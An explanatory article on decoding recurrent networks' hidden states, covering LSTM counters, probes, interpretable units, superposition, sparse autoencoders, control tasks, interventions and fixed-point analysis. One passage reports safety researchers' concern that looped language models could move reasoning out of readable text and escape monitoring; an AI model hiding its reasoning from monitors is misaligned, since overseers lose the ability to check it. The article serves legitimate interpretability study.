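# Interpretability of recurrent neural networks: can their hidden states be decoded?

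## Recurrent networks, hidden states and what decoding means

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each item to the next. Engineers have used such networks to recognise speech and handwriting, to translate, and to predict text. In all these tasks the right output depends on earlier input, and a plain recurrent network's only record of that input is its hidden state.

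The numbers in a hidden state are "hidden" only in the sense that they are neither the network's input nor its output. Anyone who runs the network can copy them all. Whether a person can recover specific content from them, such as a word, a count or a plan, is a separate question. Researchers call this recovery decoding. It is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. This work predates today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman was analysing the path that a small recurrent network's hidden state took as the network read a sentence word by word.

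### The update and the gates

At step $t$ the network combines the old state $h_{t-1}$ with the current input $x_t$ to produce a new state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The starting state is usually all zeros. Training sets the weights inside $f$, and the network applies the same $f$ at every step. Information about the tenth input must therefore survive ninety applications of $f$ to affect the hundredth state.

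The simplest common choice of $f$ is the plain tanh network, also called the Elman network:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ multiplies the input, the matrix $U$ multiplies the old state, and $b$ is a list of constants. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. A separate output layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector called the memory cell, $c_t$, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so that it lets through all of an entry, part of it or nothing. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of a newly computed candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much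 of the memory shows in $h_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)\\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. Both $c_t$ and $h_t$ pass to the next step, so together they make up the LSTM's hidden state. The update for $c_t$ adds to the old memory without squashing the sum, so a memory cell can grow past 1.

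### A network run by hand

Suppose the task is to check whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. One memory cell is enough to keep count. The input $x_t$ is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. Every gate has a bias of 10 and no other weights, so it stays almost fully open, at $\sigma(10) \approx 0.99995$. The candidate value is $\tanh(10x_t)$, which is almost exactly +1 for an a and −1 for a b. On the string a, a, b, b, the network runs as follows.

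| Step | Input | Candidate value | Memory cell $c_t$ | Exposed value $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | +1 | 0.99995 | 0.76 |
| 2 | a | +1 | 1.99986 | 0.96 |
| 3 | b | −1 | 0.99982 | 0.76 |
| 4 | b | −1 | −0.00018 | 0.00 |

The memory cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the output layer only has to test whether this difference is close to zero. A complete checker would need another unit to reject strings in which an a comes after a b. The gates never quite reach 1, so a little of the count is lost at each step, which causes the small errors in the fourth column.

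A plain tanh network with all its weights set to 1 fails on the same four letters. Its state goes through 0.76, 0.94, −0.06 and −0.78, because tanh shrinks the effect of the second *a* much more than that of the *b*'s. Smaller weights keep the state in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, so the network can handle short strings, but a long enough string pushes the state out of that region. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) show in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that, with numbers of limited precision, an LSTM can count without a built-in limit but a tanh network cannot.

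Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on this task, with strings of up to 100 a's. Their LSTM had ten memory cells, and a plot of those cells over 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's clearly showed the count rising and falling. The learned counter was less exact than the one above, and past 256 a's the network began to accept strings with one b too many. They also trained a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM whose state stays between −1 and 1. It classified 87.0% of random test strings correctly, compared with the LSTM's 100%, and its ten numbers showed no clear counter. Evidently, a network can do a task fairly well with a state that nobody can read by eye, even when a readable solution exists.

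### Recurrence over time and recurrence over depth

All the networks so far are recurrent over time, meaning that the state passes from one input position to the next. State-space models such as Mamba are too. Their state is usually a larger block of numbers, and its update is linear in the old state. At each step, part of the old content decays and something computed from the new input is added. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) groups such designs under linear-state recurrence.

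The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works differently. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If $r_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

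$$r'_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}), \qquad r_\ell = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

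Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights and runs once per token, so there is no recurrence over depth. Whether there is recurrence over time is less clear. The model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* treats as in effect its hidden state, although the cache grows with the text while an LSTM's state has a fixed size. The tokens it generates are also fed back as input, so when a model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, its longer computations pass repeatedly through words that a person can read.

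A looped transformer sends the vectors through the same layers several times before it emits a token. This is recurrence over depth, a term that *T^2MLR* (2026) traces to the Universal Transformers of 2018. In a September 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka calculates the layer counts for some recent models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per token, and Ouro 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Huginn loops four layers between two opening and two closing ones, and the user chooses the number of loops; 32 loops make 132 layer applications per token. Attention still moves information between positions on every pass. One system can also combine both kinds of recurrence. The transformers Coconut and CODI, for example, feed the final vector at one position into the input of the next, which is recurrence over time.

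The old question about hidden states matters again in 2026 because of looping. Several groups have released looped language models of 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) finds that researchers often overlook the states between passes. Safety researchers fear that looping, which OpenAI reportedly uses in GPT-6 Astra, will spread and move reasoning out of readable text (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*).

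### Presence, extractability and use

A researcher who reports decoding something from a hidden state may be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence. The weakest claim, presence, is that the state carries information about the content, so knowing the state helps someone guess the content. Presence is easy to achieve, since even an exact copy of a sentence contains its tense, topic and grammar, and copying involves no analysis of them.

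Extractability is a stronger claim than presence because it requires that a simple reader can get the content out. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from the network's activity while the network stays fixed. A network's state can contain far more than a probe can extract. Weiss and colleagues describe a theoretical construction that packs a stack of symbols into one number, dividing the number by four each time a new symbol goes in. Every symbol is present until the computer runs out of digits, but a linear probe, which can only weight and add its inputs, could not even count the symbols reliably.

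Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes, because a more powerful probe may memorise its training examples or work out the property itself instead of reading it from the state. Others argue for the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the state holds. Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify what they are testing, because a powerful probe is well suited to testing whether information is present but poorly suited to testing how easily it can be extracted.

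The strongest claim is that the network uses the content, meaning that its later computation depends on it. No probe can establish this, however accurate, because researchers train the probe separately and it plays no part in the network's computation. To test for use, researchers must change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. The hand-built counter passes such a test. After two a's, its memory cell holds a value of about 2. If that value is changed to 5, the count returns to zero only after five b's.

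Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, show that information can be present in a network, and even fairly easy to extract, when it doesn't help with the network's task. They trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they used only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense, it was right 80 to 83% of the time.

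Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61 and 64%, again with little difference between the two sets of networks. The filter for past tense was imperfect (its labels agreed with an existing benchmark 89% of the time), so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through. In a second experiment without this weakness, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect from the network's state, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. Networks with smaller states kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because their states have spare room.

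The distinction matters just as much for transformers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the residual stream contains much information that never shows up in the next-token prediction, and that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

### Why having the numbers is not enough

A system can be hard to explain even when every part of it is visible. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to the chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari video game console. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that produced about 1.5 gigabytes of state per second. In one analysis, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing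 any of 1,565 others changed nothing, and some removals stopped only one game. It would be a mistake to call a transistor in this last group a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each does some small general job, such as part of an addition. Interventions on neural networks can be misread in the same way. If breaking a component makes the output worse, the component matters, but the result doesn't reveal much about what it computes. The overwritten counter is better evidence, because the interpretation predicted a particular new behaviour, the wait for five b's.

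Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, attribute the difficulty of understanding a network to training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and engineers understand those lines well. The trained network has millions of weights, and neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They suspect that networks trained on a complicated world are more like Go than tic-tac-toe.

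Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, take a more usable test from the physicist Richard Feynman: people understand a set of equations when they can say something about the solutions without solving them. The hand-built counter passes this test. Anyone who has seen how it works can predict that it will accept 50 a's followed by 50 b's, and that the leak will make the count wrong over a long enough string. Such statements are still rare for large trained networks, and Barez and colleagues judge that explanations of these networks' mechanisms are often incomplete. But Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about describing a whole network. Decoding only requires describing how the network represents something specific, such as a count, a belief or a plan, and that description may be short even if the whole network has no short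 description.

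## Single units and trained probes

A hidden state is easiest to decode when a single entry, or unit, holds the content, as the memory cell of the hand-built counter does. Ordinary training does not encourage this, but between 2015 and 2019 three groups found such units in networks trained only to predict text.

### Units with a readable job

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers, and the one-layer versions had between 64 and 512 memory cells. The researchers coloured each character according to the value of one cell and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high on each line and fell steadily until the line break, so it indicated the position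 in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and the value of one cell increased as the code was indented further.

Training sent error signals back over only 100 characters, so it could not directly teach a cell to remember anything for longer. But in one example, the quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that it developed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. They did not remove or overwrite any cells, so their evidence shows that the information is easy to extract, but not whether the network uses it.

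In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of a review, and training took about a month on four graphics processors. The team then ran it on film reviews and fitted a linear classifier to its final state to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on a single unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The team also overwrote this unit's value.

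Radford and colleagues next held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The samples were mostly praise at +1 and mostly complaints at −1. Some of the −1 samples also contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses the unit, but the team published ten samples and did not measure how often the effect occurred.

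Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested how each unit of a network affected its ability to match verbs to their subjects. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", for example, the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. The network passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet". The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test on 600 sentences of each type. Units 776 and 988 had by far the largest effect.

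| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 removed | Unit 988 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

A dash means that accuracy fell by less than ten points. Guessing would give 50%. The network needs unit 776 to retain the number of a plural subject and unit 988 to retain that of a singular one, mainly when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb.

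An LSTM unit keeps its content when its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0. The gates of both number units, 776 and 988, had roughly these values between the subject and the verb. To find out what set the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose values predicted how deeply a word was nested in the grammar of its sentence. One of them, unit 1150, was positive from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections raised the number units' forget gates and lowered their input gates more strongly than any other unit's connections did. Unit 1150 therefore signals when the number units should hold the number. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

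### Why most units respond to several things

Such units are unusual. Lakretz and colleagues found other units that tracked grammar, but could not easily interpret how their values changed over a sentence. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the relation between units and words as many-to-many, because one unit responds to many words and one word changes many units. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

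The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the state. Suppose a network has two units and must store three features, A, B and C, which seldom occur together. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Multiplying the state by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a reading for that feature. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. The first unit responds to all three features, so someone who looked at it alone would find no single meaning. If A and B occur together, the reading for each is only 0.5, and if all three occur together, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore suits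 rare features. It becomes more useful in large states, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the number of units.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three reasons besides superposition that a unit may respond to several features. The simplest is that the features may be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the units. For example, if two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both units respond to both features, even though two units can represent both without interference.

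An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which Radford and colleagues suggest may make a feature more likely to be stored in one unit. The gates can preserve one unit's value while erasing its neighbour's, but they cannot preserve the two units' component along (1, 1) while erasing their component along (1, −1). The network has to retain grammatical number for a particular stretch of the sentence, so it makes sense for number to have its own unit, and therefore its own set of gates.

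### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers can try to find the directions instead of inspecting units. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed a tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a state $x$ as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list. With $E$ for the rewriting step and $D$ for the rebuilding step, training minimises the following quantity, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets it out:

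$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert E(x) \rVert_1\ \right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the list, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. When $D$ is linear, each entry has its own direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs the state as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. An ideal autoencoder for the two-unit example would have one entry each for A, B and C. A person names each entry by reading the passages where it is largest. The formula doesn't measure whether an entry makes sense to people or whether the network uses it, so a named feature is still a hypothesis.

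Most studies that use autoencoders on recurrent models have applied them to Mamba's residual stream, not to the state that passes from token to token. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared features in Mamba and in a transformer and found that most were quite similar. It also warns that autoencoders find only some of a model's true features, if such features exist, and may merge several into one.

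Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report an even closer match, but their evidence is weak. They ran Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and looked for the best Pythia partner for each of 12,288 Mamba features. They counted a feature as active on a token if its value was above zero, and scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was. They called a pair aligned if it scored above 0.35, and 99.98% of the Mamba features passed. But no pair scored above 0.42, and they did not measure what unrelated features would score. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance.

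One of the few Mamba features that fell short responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish phrase. Nagaraj and colleagues call it a "junk drawer" and suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated oddities together. A single example can't establish that, especially since the Mamba autoencoder had far fewer features than the Pythia one, which had 32,768.

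*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies the idea to the recurrent state itself. In Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design used in the Qwen3.5 models, the state is a matrix. Each token writes to it by adding an outer product $k v^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $k_i v_j$. Later tokens read the state with a query vector. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's features have the wrong shape to replace one of these writes, so Young built one whose features, called atoms, are themselves outer products.

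That allowed a direct test in Qwen3.5-0.8B. At positions where an atom was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the atom and let the model continue. The score was the divergence between the model's new and original next-token predictions, where zero means no difference. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random atom. Across 4,851 positions in three layers, the atom gave a lower divergence than deletion 92.4% of the time. The atoms therefore capture part of what the writes do, though deletion is a weak baseline.

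The same experiments give reasons to doubt that the atoms are units the network itself uses. Only 316 of the 2,048 atoms in the main dictionary were active on held-out text. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting weights, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared in closely similar form. In a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, atoms did better than deletion only 48% of the time, even though that autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately. Accurate reconstruction evidently does not guarantee that the atoms correspond to anything the model does.

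### Training a probe

With a probe, by contrast, the researcher chooses what information to look for before examining the hidden states. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this for grammatical number in *Under the Hood*, using the same Wikipedia-trained LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later analyzed. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on a set of sentences and save its activity after each word. Giulianelli and colleagues used 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and saved the hidden vector, the memory cell and the three gates of both layers.
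2. Label each saved vector with the right answer, here $y = 1$ if the main verb is plural and $y = 0$ if it is singular.
3. Fit the probe while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ from a saved vector $h$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to $y$.
4. Measure accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen.

Giulianelli and colleagues split the test sentences by whether the LSTM later preferred the correct verb. Averaged over the words, the probe on the second layer's memory cell was right 91% of the time when it did and 65% when it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so some errors begin when the LSTM stores the subject badly.

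They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes from the middle of the sentence worked at neighbouring positions, but the probe trained at the subject did poorly at later ones. The network keeps the number but represents it differently over time, so a probe fitted at one position can miss information that is still in the state. Lakretz and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a probe on all the units except the two number units. After a second noun with the opposite number, the probe ranked nearly every sentence the wrong way round, which is too consistent to be chance. It did so because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

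Probes can also test which procedure a network follows. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained gated recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to solve sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. They first plotted the activity of each unit in their best network. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but the output layer hardly used one of them, and other units seemed to have several functions. The researchers therefore described two possible strategies and worked out what the network would have to store for each.

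Under the recursive strategy, the network computes each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished outer results on a stack. Under the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts the next number depending on the earlier minus signs. Both give −1 for the sum above, but their intermediate values differ.

| Just after reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
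| Recursive: value of the current bracket | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues call their probes diagnostic classifiers. For each row, they trained a linear probe to predict its values from the hidden state. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. On sums of the same length, another probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the network was due to add or subtract.

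Comparing two strategies is more informative than a single high score, because both reach the same answer and some correlation is expected whichever one the network uses. The fit to the cumulative strategy was still imperfect. The decoded total drifted smoothly, whereas a true running total would jump at each number and then stay constant until the next. The probe also did badly on sums whose brackets all close at the end, although these should be easy under the cumulative strategy, which needs no stack for them. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network only roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

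### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can score perfectly on labels that mean nothing. Take a state with 1,000 units, save 1,000 states and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Put the states in the rows of a matrix $H$ and the labels in a vector $y$. If the states are in general position, which here means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, $H$ has an inverse and the weights

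$$w = H^{-1} y$$

satisfy $Hw = y$ exactly. The probe gets all 1,000 training labels right, yet on new states it will be right about half the time. Doubling the data does not remove the problem. With 2,000 states in general position, a linear probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings without an error.

Testing on held-out data reveals this failure, provided that the held-out states are really new. Neighbouring words in a sentence produce similar states, so all the states from one sentence should go in either the training set or the test set. The score should also be compared with that of always guessing the most common label.

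Accuracy on held-out data does not show whether the network learned anything, however, because even a recurrent network with random weights retains information about its input that a probe can learn to use. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports this comparison for ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer identified the part of speech of a word with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received the same word vectors.

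Another risk is that the probe recognises words and memorises the answer for each. "Table" is usually a noun, so a probe that can identify the word needs no analysis of the sentence, and it will do well on held-out sentences because the same words come up again. Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, the same number as there are parts of speech, and the word keeps its tag wherever it appears. They then train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Since the tags have no linguistic content, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

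$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| State | Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

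The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on parts of speech and over 21 points on random tags, so its high part-of-speech accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units left that accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity also distinguishes ELMo's second layer from the untrained network, while accuracy alone barely does. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo computed.

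Selectivity on a control task depends on the hidden state as well as the probe, because a state that makes word identity easy to read also makes random tags easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried a control task on a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that random tags measure only the probe. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same state.

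Researchers can sometimes decode hidden states with the network's own output layer instead of training a probe. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to predict a later board in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They never showed the networks the boards in between. They then fed the intermediate hidden states into the layer that normally produces the final board. When the network took three steps, one for each step of the game, the decoded boards matched the true intermediate boards almost every time, scoring 0.99 where 1 was a complete match.

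But Wichers and colleagues had made this result more likely by also training the networks to redraw the starting board, which pushes the states towards a form that the output layer can draw. Without that extra training, the score was 0.56. The method did not work on a larger network trained on chess.

### Testing use by intervention

None of these checks shows that a network uses the decoded content. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained probes on an LSTM that filled in missing word endings in Basque. The probes could largely recover the necessary grammatical information from the LSTM's state, even where it predicted the wrong ending. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of the answers themselves.

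To test for use, Giulianelli and colleagues turned their probe into a tool for changing the state. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject and asked the probe for the number of the verb. Then they moved the state slightly in the direction that would bring the probe's answer closer to the truth, and let the LSTM read on. For the linear probe described above, with the usual training loss, this correction is

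$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, the change raised accuracy on the verb from 78.1% to 85.4% in natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% in nonsense sentences with the same grammar. It should have had little effect on the verb if the network did not use the direction $w$. The predictions for the other words in a sample sentence hardly changed.

The first of these gains is only three sentences, from 32 to 35 correct out of 41 natural sentences. The nonsense sentences are better evidence, with a rise from 261 to 279 correct out of 369. The correction requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it tests the interpretation but could not by itself repair the model.

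Removing a unit, or ablation, tests whether the network needs it, while setting the unit to a chosen value tests whether that value steers the output in the predicted way, as it did for the sentiment unit. Damage after a removal is weaker evidence of what a unit does, just as a chip's failure to run Donkey Kong without a certain transistor doesn't show that the transistor is specific to that game. Removal also sets the unit to zero, and if the unit is seldom near zero, the network may fail simply because its state has become abnormal. It helps to compare the damage with that from random changes of similar size, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they compared their removals of groups of units with 1,000 removals of randomly chosen groups.

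A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. The content may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe can't read. On the task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, though the larger probe also memorised random answers more easily. The content may also have changed form since the step on which the probe was trained, as grammatical number did. Or the researcher may have trained the probe to predict slightly the wrong quantity. For example, a network that blends each number gradually into its total will never match a target total that changes all at once.

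If an intervention has no effect, the network may be ignoring the content or keeping a second copy of it. In the easiest sentences that Lakretz and colleagues tested, such as "the boy probably greets the guy", ten units carried the number of the latest noun. Removing any single unit did almost nothing, but removing all ten together did significant damage.

The size of the change also matters. Young tried to make Qwen3.5-0.8B produce chosen words by writing to its state at three successive positions. The share of continuations that contained the chosen word rose from 8.3% to 25.0% when the writes were three times as large as the model's own, but was only 16.7% when they were six times as large.

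The choice of test sentences can also hide a unit's effect. Removing the singular unit, 988, lowered accuracy by less than ten points on a large collection of natural sentences, most of which did not depend on it. Its role became clear only in sentences written to place a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb.

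## Fixed points and trajectories of the hidden state

A probe is applied to the hidden state at one moment. It can recover whether a subject is singular or plural after a given word, but it doesn't show how the network carries that information to the next word. To study how one state turns into the next, researchers treat the trained network as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and input. The possible states form a space with one dimension per unit. As the network processes a sequence, its state follows a path through this space, called a trajectory.

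### How to find fixed points

A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself as long as the input stays constant. The update of a network with hundreds of units is too complicated to analyse everywhere at once, but close to a fixed point it is almost linear, and linear systems have exact solutions. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) used this fact to build a procedure for networks that run in continuous time. The version for networks that update in discrete steps goes as follows.

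1. Hold the input $x$ constant, usually at zero, and measure how far one update moves the state $h$:
$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$
This quantity is zero exactly when $h$ is a fixed point.
2. Run the trained network on its task and save many of its states. Starting from each one, adjust $h$ until $q$ is as small as possible, and leave the weights alone. Different starts can lead to different fixed points.
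3. At each solution $h^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial h_j$. It describes what happens to a small displacement from the fixed point:
$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$
For the plain tanh network, $J_{ij} = (1 - (h^*_i)^2)\,U_{ij}$.
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $J$. An eigenvector is a direction in which $J$ only rescales a displacement, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. The displacement decays if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, persists if it is close to 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the state also rotates.

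If small perturbations decay in every direction, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states converge to it. If they decay in some directions and grow in others, it is a saddle. Minimising $q$ can find saddles, whereas running the network forwards until it settles finds only attractors, and running it backwards finds only points that repel in every direction.

An eigenvalue also gives a memory time. After $k$ steps a displacement has changed by a factor of $\lambda^k$. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives

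$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

which is the number of steps in which a decaying displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. The hand-built counter's memory cell keeps a fraction 0.99995 of its content at each step, so its memory time is about 22,000 steps.

### One unit that stores one bit

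The smallest useful example has a single unit and no input:

$$h \leftarrow \tanh(1.5\,h)$$

With one unit, the Jacobian is just the slope of this function, $1.5\,(1 - h^2)$ at a fixed point.

| Fixed point | Slope | Nearby states | Memory time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.858 | 0.395 | move towards it | 1.1 steps |
| 0 | 1.5 | move away from it | 2.5 steps (growth) |
| +0.858 | 0.395 | move towards it | 1.1 steps |

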